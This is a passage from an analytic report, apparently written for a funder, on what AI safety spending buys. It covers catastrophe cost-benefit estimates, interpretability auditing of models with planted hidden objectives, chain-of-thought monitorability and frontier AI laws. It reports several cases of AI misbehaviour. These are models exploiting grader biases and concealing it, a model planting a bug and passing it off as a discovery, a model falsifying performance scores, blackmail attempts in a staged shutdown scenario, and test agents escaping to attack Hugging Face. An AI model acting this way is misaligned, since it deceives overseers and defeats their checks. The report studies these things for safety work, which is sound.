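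Shulman and Thornley expect their whole list of measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. An American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion comes from saving Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

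The estimate of effectiveness is again the weak point. The figure of 0.1 percentage points comes from a thought experiment in which the reader imagines many worlds like ours and asks whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Shulman and Thornley find this plausible, and the claim is modest, but it is no better measured than Jones's elasticity.

Little of the money is for AI, either. The itemised costs add up to $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion is for biological defences and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The list as a whole would still pass even if an AI programme of that size were a poor investment.

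The method gives a break-even point for the AI part alone. At the same cautious prices, $10 billion of AI safety work breaks even if it lowers the probability of such a catastrophe by about one in 65,000. For the foundation's $6 million, the figure is about one in 108 million. Nobody can observe changes that small, but the foundation can ask the model-internals laboratory to explain, step by step, how its work could lower the probability by that much.

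### Asteroids and free riders

Societies do not always spend what these calculations recommend. *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier's (2025) comment on Jones, looks at US spending on defence against asteroids, which also threaten everyone at once. In 2022 NASA crashed a probe into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier puts the cost of the wider programme at $3 billion, a generous estimate, and guesses that it has halved the risk of an asteroid devastating the United States. Over ten years that saves about 4,100 American lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. The equivalent value in Jones's model is $7.5 million.

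One explanation for the low spending is that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Jones has to assume the two are equivalent, which Lashkari also questions. Another explanation is that voters want protection but can't tell whether the government is buying enough of it. A poll that Chevalier cites favours this second explanation: only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and 60% thought it should be the agency's top priority. If the second explanation is right, the low spending shows how governments behave and is weak evidence of what protection is worth. Chevalier herself accepts that society should invest significantly against AI risk.

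Asteroid defence may also be an unusually cheap precedent. Lashkari estimates that the US spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on preventing and mitigating climate change, close to the 1% that Jones considers a minimum.

Free riding is a harder problem for AI safety than for asteroid defence. Other countries benefit from American asteroid defence without paying for it, and they could do the same with American research on alignment. Shulman and Thornley's calculation partly answers this, because it counts only American lives and the benefits still exceed the costs. But Chevalier also considers a problem that asteroid programmes don't have. If the United States slowed its own AI development, other countries could respond by taking more risks, which would cancel some of the benefit.

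### Could too much money do harm?

Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarised Jones's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), meaning that the field needs over a thousand times as much money. A commenter asked how much risk reduction Jones assumed per dollar and worried that a "tsunami of money", such as $100 billion a year, would do more harm than good. As evidence, the commenter said that many people working on AI risk already accuse one another of making it worse.

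On Jones's curve, more spending can only lower the risk. Suppose instead that a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.02 points, a fifth of what the programme would achieve if it were certain to work. If the two chances were equal, the expected reduction would be zero however much was spent.

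Safety spending can backfire in ordinary ways. Research meant to make models more reliable can also make them more capable, which brings dangerous models closer. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how fast AI develops, so it is hard to treat mitigation as a separate expense. He put American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP at the time. If the government had suddenly spent 1.8% of GDP on mitigation, it would have spent more on safety than the whole country was investing in AI, and would have had to hire many of the same people.

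This is a stronger argument against sudden growth than against gradual growth. Funders can expand a programme in stages, stop paying for projects that speed up AI, and save the money they can't yet use well. Coefficient Giving is already limited mainly by staff time. It would struggle to choose good projects for ten times its present budget next year, but it might manage in five years if it began training people now.

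### The case for spending early

In Jones's model, the optimal annual budget is larger when the danger is nearer. It is 16.9% of GDP if the danger comes in five years and 10.2% if it comes in twenty, because spending can be spread over more years. The levels are doubtful for the reasons above, but the direction makes sense. The result also depends on the assumption that money is equally useful in every year, which is unlikely. A new laboratory needs time to recruit, get access to models and learn from its first mistakes, so a grant in the last year before the danger may produce very little.

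Safety knowledge gained early also protects for longer. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes this effect in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which models a single AI company dividing its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers a "takeoff period" in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. In the reference case, this period lasts 18 months, and the company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

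The danger in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Risk accumulates each month a capable system is in use, and each step up in capability adds further risk, however quickly the company takes it. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces both kinds of risk from then on. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how long any capability can be delayed.

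Gan finds that the ratio of safety compute to compute that serves customers should start high and then fall. Safety research can still grow as the ratio falls, because total compute doubles every six months. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period and the company puts that compute into early safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. In a version where the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

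Those starting probabilities are assumptions that Gan either took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, or varied. The 24-point improvement also depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces useful knowledge, and Jones's model has the same gap. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra and wrote the simulation code under Gan's direction, so independent replication would be useful.

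Older economic models tend to recommend the opposite timing, with safety spending rising as society gets richer and extra consumption matters less. Gan gives three reasons for the difference. The regulator's limit treats a lost service as equally bad at every date, the danger ends with the takeoff period, and safety learning depends on the share of compute it gets, not the amount. The case for spending early depends heavily on the last assumption. Compute grows eightfold in 18 months, so if learning depended on the amount, a month of research at the end would be much more productive than a month at the start.

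Compute for safety can come from capability research instead of customers. This slows the arrival of dangerous models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also delays customers' gains from better models. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers sacrifices less as long as they will get more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period. If capability research starts with more than about 64% of the compute, taking it from there sacrifices less. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so that company would sacrifice less by slowing capability research.

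Other proposals set a spending target without deriving it from a model. Gan recalls that OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superhuman AI, over four years, and that a group led by Yoshua Bengio called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Either would be far above the 5% in Gan's reference case. But a foundation's grants can do little to bring about this spending, because AI companies decide how to use their own chips.

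### The case for waiting

Waiting lets a funder learn which risks are real and which projects work. Lashkari makes a related criticism of Jones, whose model has a single decision at the start. In practice, people learn about the danger as AI develops and can change the budget in response. A foundation that spends all its $6 million this year will have none of it left to act on next year's discoveries.

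Gan finds that this flexibility may be worth less than it seems. Among rules that keep the safety share constant, the only kind Gan tested, a regulator who fixes the share before knowing how well safety research works does nearly as well as one who knows from the start. This doesn't hold when safety research also advances capability, because the regulator then doesn't know how much would be lost under a given rule. However, a funder choosing between very different projects has more to learn than a regulator choosing one percentage.

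The stronger reason to wait is that AI may make safety research much cheaper. If AI systems can write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, a project that now takes a team a year might soon cost a fraction of what it does today. Funders have to weigh that saving against the protection lost in the meantime.

Suppose the danger lasts five years, with the same risk each year, and every safety finding removes a small, fixed share of the risk still to come. A finding bought today covers five years, and one bought two years from now covers three. If AI halves the cost of research every year, the money that buys one finding today will buy four in two years. Four findings that cover three years each are worth more than one that covers five, so the funder should wait.

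However, the funder should not wait until the end, because little risk is left to reduce by then. If costs halve every year, the best time to buy is about 17 months before the danger ends, however long it lasts. If costs fall by a quarter each year, the best time is about three and a half years before the end. In a dangerous period of only 18 months, like Gan's, a funder should spend almost immediately in either case. Similarly, Gan's advice to spend early can fail if safety research becomes more productive fast enough.

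Nobody knows when the dangerous period will end, or whether it has begun. A funder who expects it to last ten years and waits for lower prices could miss it entirely, but spending everything now because it might last only two years would leave nothing for later if it lasted ten. Spending some money each year is a reasonable hedge, though it will never be the best plan in hindsight.

Total costs will also fall more slowly than the cost of running experiments. Suppose a project costs $100,000, of which $80,000 pays for research and $20,000 pays experts to check the results. If AI makes the research ten times cheaper and the checking costs the same, the project still costs $28,000, more than a quarter of the original cost. Checking may even become more expensive, because a model with hidden aims could produce safety research that looks sound but isn't, and experts would have to examine its work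 more carefully than a colleague's.

Those experts take years to train, which is a reason to pay for their training before research becomes cheap. The same is true of a regulator's inspectors and a hospital's emergency staff. A funder who expects AI to do most of the research in three years could reasonably spend money now on training people instead of on experiments.

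## What does money spent on interpretability research buy?

An interpretability grant pays for people to build tools that read a model's internal activity, for the computing time those tools need, and for experiments that test whether they work. The tools are meant to eventually catch flaws that ordinary testing would miss. Since 2025 researchers have tested this fairly directly by planting flaws in models and counting how often each tool helps an investigator find them. The tools help in some of these experiments, but cheaper methods often do as well or better.

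A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through dozens of layers of calculation. Each layer produces several thousand numbers for every token, called activations. A single activation rarely means anything to people, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns across many activations that correspond to a concept such as "French" or "danger".

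### Reading the activations

The cheapest tool is a probe, like the classifier that detected the hidden 2024 trigger in the coding model. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects harmful and harmless prompts, records the activations h at one layer for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

probability of a harmful request = σ(w · h + b)

comes out high for the harmful prompts and low for the rest. The function σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new prompts, the activations must contain the information. But a model can hold information that it never uses, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A probe also finds only what its maker decided to look for.

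A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a separate network that turns an activation x into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. Training adjusts the network to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The left-hand term measures the error in rebuilding, and the right-hand term charges a price, λ, for feature activity. A higher λ leaves fewer active features and a worse copy. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "criticism of government".

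Sparse autoencoders can turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for, but this does not prove that the model uses those concepts in its calculations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Reconstructing the data well is therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features.

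To trace a computation, researchers take a single prompt and work backwards from the answer, estimating how strongly each active feature influenced the features in later layers. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph. Gurnee and colleagues drew one for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. It contained features for 21, 42 and 49, in that order, and another for "doubled" that influenced the feature for 42. The graph was an incomplete hypothesis about how the model got to 49, since most of the influence on the answer passed through activity that the method could not identify.

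Researchers can test such a hypothesis by adding a feature's direction to the activations, removing it or swapping it for another, and then letting the model continue. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "doubled" with "tripled", the model's answer changed from 49 (21 × 2 + 7) to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). Replacing 42 with 63 pushed the model towards 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 pushed it towards 133 (63 × 2 + 7). Each time, the rest of the calculation was correct given the change, which is hard to explain unless the model was using the intermediate results.

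Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, though, so the first addition probably happens somewhere the method can't detect. An intervention can also disrupt a model in unintended ways, and one that works on a few prompts may fail on others.

### Finding planted flaws

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an auditing game that is the best-known test of whether any of this helps. They trained a model on claims that the automated graders used in its training had certain biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others also had its weights (the numbers set in training)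 and its training data.

The successful teams had two advantages at once, so interpretability may not explain the difference. Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning, which involves no interpretability, was a good way to solve the same problem. Four teams are also too few to compare tools, and participants can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got round this in *AuditBench* by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also trained the models not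 to reveal it. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. They did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

| Tool given to the investigator, besides ordinary chat | Does it look inside the model? | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0 |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | No | 53.2 |
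| Many varied openings for the model's own reply | No | 51.6 |
| None | No | 35.5 |
| Records of automated test conversations | No | 30.9 |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3 |

The three best tools use a second AI model to write a wide variety of inputs, and none needs access to activations. Steering towards honesty made results worse, because steered models often produced false reports of their own faults and the investigator wasted effort on them.

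Other interpretability tools did better, but only on some of the target models. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five interpretability tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models trained hardest not to confess, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. These models are probably the better guide to a system that hides its aims well, though Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their targets most resembles future frontier models.

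One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features about regulation that the investigator could ask about. It did better still, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs, when it could make the model continue varied texts. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the interpretability tools helped the investigator find this behaviour, but making the model write its users' messages exposed it in nearly every run, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

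The tools could be more useful than these results suggest. In one case, the autoencoder found features related to programming problems and test formats, a clue that the model cheated on coding tests. The investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and missed it, but a more capable investigator might have made the connection. Flaws that arise by accident could be harder to find, though, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour leaves unusually clear traces in its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game in which investigators without access to the internals could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, so such access may matter more for detecting that kind of flaw than for detecting flattery.

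### When simpler methods win

Interpretability researchers put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders in 2024, but the case for them weakened sharply the next year. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Classifiers based on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also need much less compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team cut back its basic research on autoencoders.

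Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same on other tasks. Autoencoders at first appeared good at spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they had wanted autoencoders to do better, but the apparent advantages kept disappearing when they looked hard for simpler methods that did as well.

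Marks thinks people have read too much into the classification results. He argues that even if an autoencoder listed a model's concepts perfectly, a classifier built on a few of those concepts might not do much better than an ordinary probe on new kinds of prompt. He expects interpretability to be more useful where nobody can collect the right examples. For instance, it might be very difficult to gather data that distinguishes a model giving the answer it has worked out from one giving the answer it predicts people will believe. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that this problem would arise often in practice, because people could put a lot of effort into creating the data instead.

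Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's language model interpretability team, replied that his change of mind rested on more than one experiment. He said that several practical applications had failed, the autoencoders had technical faults, and the few successes seemed contrived or only suggested ideas. Funders can learn from this without settling the theoretical question. The most important comparison for a new interpretability method is with methods from outside interpretability, and a proposal that compares it only with older interpretability methods leaves this out.

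### Words the model has not written

The strongest new evidence for looking inside comes from Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, who published their study in July 2026. Their method, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model is disposed to say at some later point, given its activations now. For each layer they compute

J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

J measures how a tiny change at a given layer would alter the final activations, from which the model picks its words. It is an average over many positions in 1,000 texts, so it reflects a general tendency rather than the effect of one prompt. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words gives a ranked list of words.

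Researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. While the model was reading the emails, before it had written anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "threat". It also listed "fake" and "fictional". In 180 runs the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them its written reasoning mentioned that the situation was a test.

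Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". Mentions of a test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, or 7%. It still refused in the great majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds. But anyone writing a safety report from the original result, zero attempts in 180 runs, would have concluded too much from it.

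Nanda, who reviewed the study for Anthropic in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), is wary of this experiment. Removing those directions may simply stop the model from writing words like "test", and not writing that it is in a test may be enough to change the model's behavior. He still expects part of the effect to be real, because the model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 original runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce the 7% rate, about four of those runs should have included an attempt. This is weak evidence against the simple explanation, since all the runs came from only six prompts.

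The lens also detected the hidden objective from the 2025 auditing game. On ordinary requests such as "What is 17 times 23?", it ranked "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words for the flawed model but never for a normal one. An older and simpler lens found neither word. Nanda was very impressed, because the original problem had taken many researchers a while, but he warned that a planted flaw can stay active in a model all the time, while a natural flaw might not.

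The study offers a training method as well as a detector. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted its work and asked for one, then tested it without interruptions. On tasks where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for ethical words raised the score to 0.22, so the improvement seems to have depended on them. Nanda liked the result but thought that other theories of how models work could have suggested the same training.

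### Interpretability in safety reports

Anthropic publishes a system card, or safety report, with each major model. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers dangerous capabilities, sabotage and awareness of being tested. Gurnee and colleagues took several of their case studies from the audit before that model's release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software, planted a bug of its own and presented it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" before the model had written anything about deception. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the performance, and the lens listed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false numbers.

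These examples help explain behaviour that the auditors could already see. They would be more valuable if a reading of a model's internals had led Anthropic to delay a release or retrain a model, but the published case studies don't describe this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, and a reader would want to know how much that verdict depends on internal evidence and how much on behaviour a model could fake.

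*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique concerning an earlier model, argues that monitoring written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down, that the card's estimate of how often the model recognises a test is too low, and that most of the evaluators belong to the same family of models and may share its blind spots. Interpretability could help detect unwritten reasoning and cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. It would help less with shared blind spots if another Claude model interprets the readings. When Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens as a tool for automated audits, Claude Opus 4.6 was both the investigator and the model under investigation.

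In those audits the lens did somewhat better than a sparse autoencoder. It roughly matched a more expensive method, which translates activations into sentences, on four of six transcripts but fell well short on the other two. In one of those two, where the model broke a rule to collect a reward, the investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10 with the sentence method. But the right answers came from earlier work with the sentence method, which gave that method a large advantage.

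### When written reasoning is harder to monitor

Most current monitoring of a model's reasoning uses its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. This costs little, because a person or another model can read it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor. If that continues in later models, developers will lose some of the protection this monitoring gives them, and tools that read reasoning from a model's activations will become more valuable.

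Nanda had explained a few months earlier why this might happen. A model can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next token, so on a hard problem it has to write down its intermediate results, where a monitor can read them. Larger models can do more steps internally, so they might eventually do the most worrying part of their reasoning without writing any of it down. For that reason, he regards reading a model's "working memory" as a backup to reading its chain of thought.

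Existing tools may not be able to meet the need this argument establishes. The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't record how concepts relate to one another, and some of its readings make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that a model could carry out a well-practised bad habit without using the part of its activity that the lens can read. According to Anthropic's own summary, most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, takes place outside that part. Some future models may reason in activations instead of words, and Nanda thinks that training them heavily to do so could make their internal states drift away from human language altogether.

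OpenAI's report is also relevant to what developers would fund without a foundation's grant. Developers that can no longer rely on a model's written reasoning have a stronger reason to pay for interpretability tools themselves. A grant then adds most where developers have little incentive to spend, such as on independent checks of whether their tools work.

### How much should anyone expect from the field?

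Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the ambitious case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the goal to an MRI scan for AI models. Developers could use it to check a model before release for problems, such as deception, that its behaviour might conceal. He wanted Anthropic to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also feared that very powerful systems could arrive before the science was ready, so on this view slow progress is a reason to spend more.

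Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied that year in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that a large model is a complex system whose behaviour can't be reduced to a set of mechanisms small enough for a person to understand. They add that one celebrated interpretability method after another has disappointed. They would rather work from the top down, starting with broad patterns of activity that accompany behaviours such as lying, and they see little use in tracing individual parts. If they are right, more money for detailed reverse-engineering will mostly buy more elaborate descriptions of a model's parts, with little gain in understanding its behaviour.

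The evidence supports Hendrycks and Hiscott on completeness. Autoencoders recover few of the true features even when those are known, and attribution graphs leave most of the influence unexplained. But their objection applies to a complete account of a model, and safety may not require one. Marks has long doubted that an exhaustive and highly accurate account would be worth much more than a rough one. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. Hendrycks and Hiscott's preferred approach also counts as interpretability research in the broad sense, so a funder who accepts their case would support different projects but could stay in the field.

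Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has moved towards a similar position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues gave up the aim of fully reverse-engineering models. They now start from problems that matter for safety, try the simplest method first, and check progress on tasks with measurable results. In his 2026 commentary, Nanda applies the same standard to the Jacobian lens. He expects it to be moderately useful for suggesting what might be wrong with a model and less useful for confirming it. He also expects many false alarms and some investigations where it doesn't help at all. He says that basically no existing interpretability technique reliably flags everything important.

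A funder also has to decide which uses of interpretability to pay for. Marks attributes only about 35% of the field's expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to supervising reasoning for which no good training examples exist. A DeepMind researcher in the same exchange said methods that don't use a model's internals can currently answer many questions about why it did something, but that this may not last. Funding interpretability is therefore partly a way to prepare for those methods failing. In *AuditBench*, no tool found the planted behaviour in more than 58% of runs, even with ten guesses, so Amodei's target of reliably detecting most problems still looks a long way off.

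### People, computing time and weights

Compute costs vary widely between methods. Sparse autoencoders are among the more expensive, and can take thousands of chip-hours to train. The Jacobian lens needs one backward calculation per prompt for each number in the activation, so 10 prompts and an activation of 5,000 numbers require 50,000 calculations. Even so, Nanda reports that building a lens from four prompts for an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight high-end chips. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, that is about $32. Training an autoencoder for 5,000 chip-hours would cost $20,000 at the same rate.

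Researchers usually cost more than computing. Suppose the model-internals laboratory spends $1 million a year. Four researchers at $200,000 each, including overheads, would take $800,000, and the remaining $200,000 would rent 50,000 chip-hours. That would pay for only ten autoencoders of that size, or for thousands of lenses, which is far more than four people could study. A laboratory that chooses cheap methods is therefore limited by its researchers' time before it runs out of chip-hours. The laboratory would also have trouble matching AI companies' salaries, so it might have to hire people early in their careers.

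Such people can do useful work. Six of the eleven *AuditBench* researchers belonged to a fellowship or training programme. Nanda and two scholars from MATS, a training programme to which two of those six also belonged, repeated parts of the Jacobian lens study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight Chinese model. A coding agent did much of the work. They confirmed the main claims but could not replicate the experiments on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because the model was weaker or because they made errors. On questions that require two facts in sequence, changing the final answer worked better than changing the intermediate fact, so a simpler explanation remains possible for that model. Such checks cost a funder very little, and a company has limited reason to pay for work that casts doubt on its own discovery.

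Money does not buy access to a closed model, but outsiders can do a good deal without it.

| Access | What researchers can do | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A company's chat or programming interface | Test behaviour, and use the best *AuditBench* tools if the company allows prewritten replies and raw text | Activations |
| Downloadable weights | Train probes and autoencoders, trace computations, change features | The most capable closed models, and often the training data |
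| Public models with planted flaws | All of that, and compare their conclusions with the known answer | Flaws that arose by accident |
| A developer's cooperation | Study commercial models and their earlier versions | Full independence from the developer |

Public materials have improved. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and investigator, and Gurnee and colleagues put readings from open models online. Hugging Face's *J-Space* walks readers through a small example on an open model. But outsiders can't easily find out how a company's training changed its model. Gurnee and colleagues compared a commercial model before and after Anthropic trained it as an assistant. They gave both versions a message from a user who had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and said the pain had gone. At that point the lens listed "dangerous" for the finished model and only words about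 pain for the earlier version. An outsider could repeat this on an open model only if its developer had released both versions.

Developers can sometimes share a method when they can't share weights. Anthropic gave Nanda's group an early draft, and he wants to use the lens in audits of Gemini, Google's model, without either company seeing the other's weights. A university laboratory could aim for the same result by publishing tools cheap enough for developers to try. Developers could still choose not to use them unless a rule required it.

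### What would show that a grant worked?

The foundation could test whether the laboratory's tool helps investigators find flaws they would otherwise miss, in models the laboratory did not use for development. It could agree on the test with the laboratory before paying, and have someone else plant the flaws. The number of papers would be little evidence of the tool's value, as would striking examples chosen by the people who built it.

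*AuditBench* suggests how large an improvement a new tool should have to show. On the models that hid their flaws best, which were trained on example conversations and most strongly trained not to confess, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. There are 14 such models, so each tool gets 224 runs. With a success rate of around 22%, chance alone would typically move the difference between two tools by about 4 points. A gain of 2 points would therefore be indistinguishable from chance, while a gain of 10 would be hard to dismiss. The true uncertainty is larger because runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so the foundation should pay for more models before more runs. The new tool would also have to beat the methods that generate varied inputs, since those don't require access to activations.

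The number of false alarms matters just as much. The method that turns activations into sentences flagged signs of unspoken test awareness at 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts. The Jacobian lens scored 0.853 at picking out those positions, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. A better detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others would raise nearly 4,900 alarms, of which about 178 would be correct. Auditors could still use it to decide which transcripts to read first, but a single alarm would not justify blocking a release.

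The most convincing result would be a developer's decision based on what the laboratory's tool found. For example, a developer might retrain a model because the tool exposed a flaw that behavioural tests had missed, and then confirm by other means that the flaw was real. That could take years and would depend partly on people the laboratory doesn't control, so it would be a poor condition for next year's payment. For the first year, the foundation could ask for a fair comparison with simple methods and agree to treat a clear failure as a useful result. DeepMind's negative findings on autoencoders met that standard and led its team to move people to other work.

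## What does regulation achieve, and what does it cost?

Laws for developers of the most capable AI models are so new that there is little evidence yet of how much they reduce risk. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models only since August of that year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect after 2026.

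One incident has already tested the first two laws. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) when some escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Neither law prevented the attack, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's rules cover it, but the response shows which legal powers are useful.

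### Four laws side by side

All four laws identify advanced models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations. The three states set a threshold ten times higher.

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the strictest duties | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
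| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents | Close to California's | California's, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
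| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 or 2028 (accounts differ) |

The state laws follow a common template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but they differ in small ways. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that in New York a model must also have more than $100 million in computing costs to count. Sources disagree on when the Illinois law and its incident reporting start. A timeline by the technology distributor Carahsoft gives 1 January 2027, whereas Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives 1 January 2028.

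The EU also has lighter rules for every provider of a general-purpose model, including a duty to publish a summary of its training data. Providers have until August 2027 to make sure that models already on the market before August 2025 comply, as the Commission explained in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

A start-up could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on a very capable model while earning only $100 million a year. Because of the revenue test, it would escape the heaviest duties in all three states, but not in the EU.

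EU and state penalties differ far more than the duties they enforce. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the highest EU fine, at 3% of revenue, is $600 million, while a $3 million state fine is 0.015% of revenue. If that developer could save $20 million by skipping some required safety work, the highest EU fine would outweigh the saving if it saw more than about a 3% chance of paying. A single $3 million fine would not outweigh the saving even if the developer were certain to pay. State regulators therefore depend heavily on court orders, bad publicity and fines for repeated violations.

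### Making developers publish their plans

Disclosure rules are the cheapest kind to enforce. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, the framework must state, among other things, the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures that would then apply, how the company protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and explain any major change within 30 days.

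Publishing a framework can reduce risk if customers, investors or staff object to a weak plan, or if the company fears that they will. It also makes the framework legally binding on large developers. A regulator can check in an afternoon whether a company has published one, but needs internal records or an insider willing to talk to find out whether the company follows it.

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers from retaliation, but the California Legislature's analysis of the bill shows that late amendments removed contractors from those protections. The amendments also moved risk assessments of models that companies use internally out of the public reports. Developers now send summaries of those assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so the public cannot see the kind of assessment most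 relevant to that attack.

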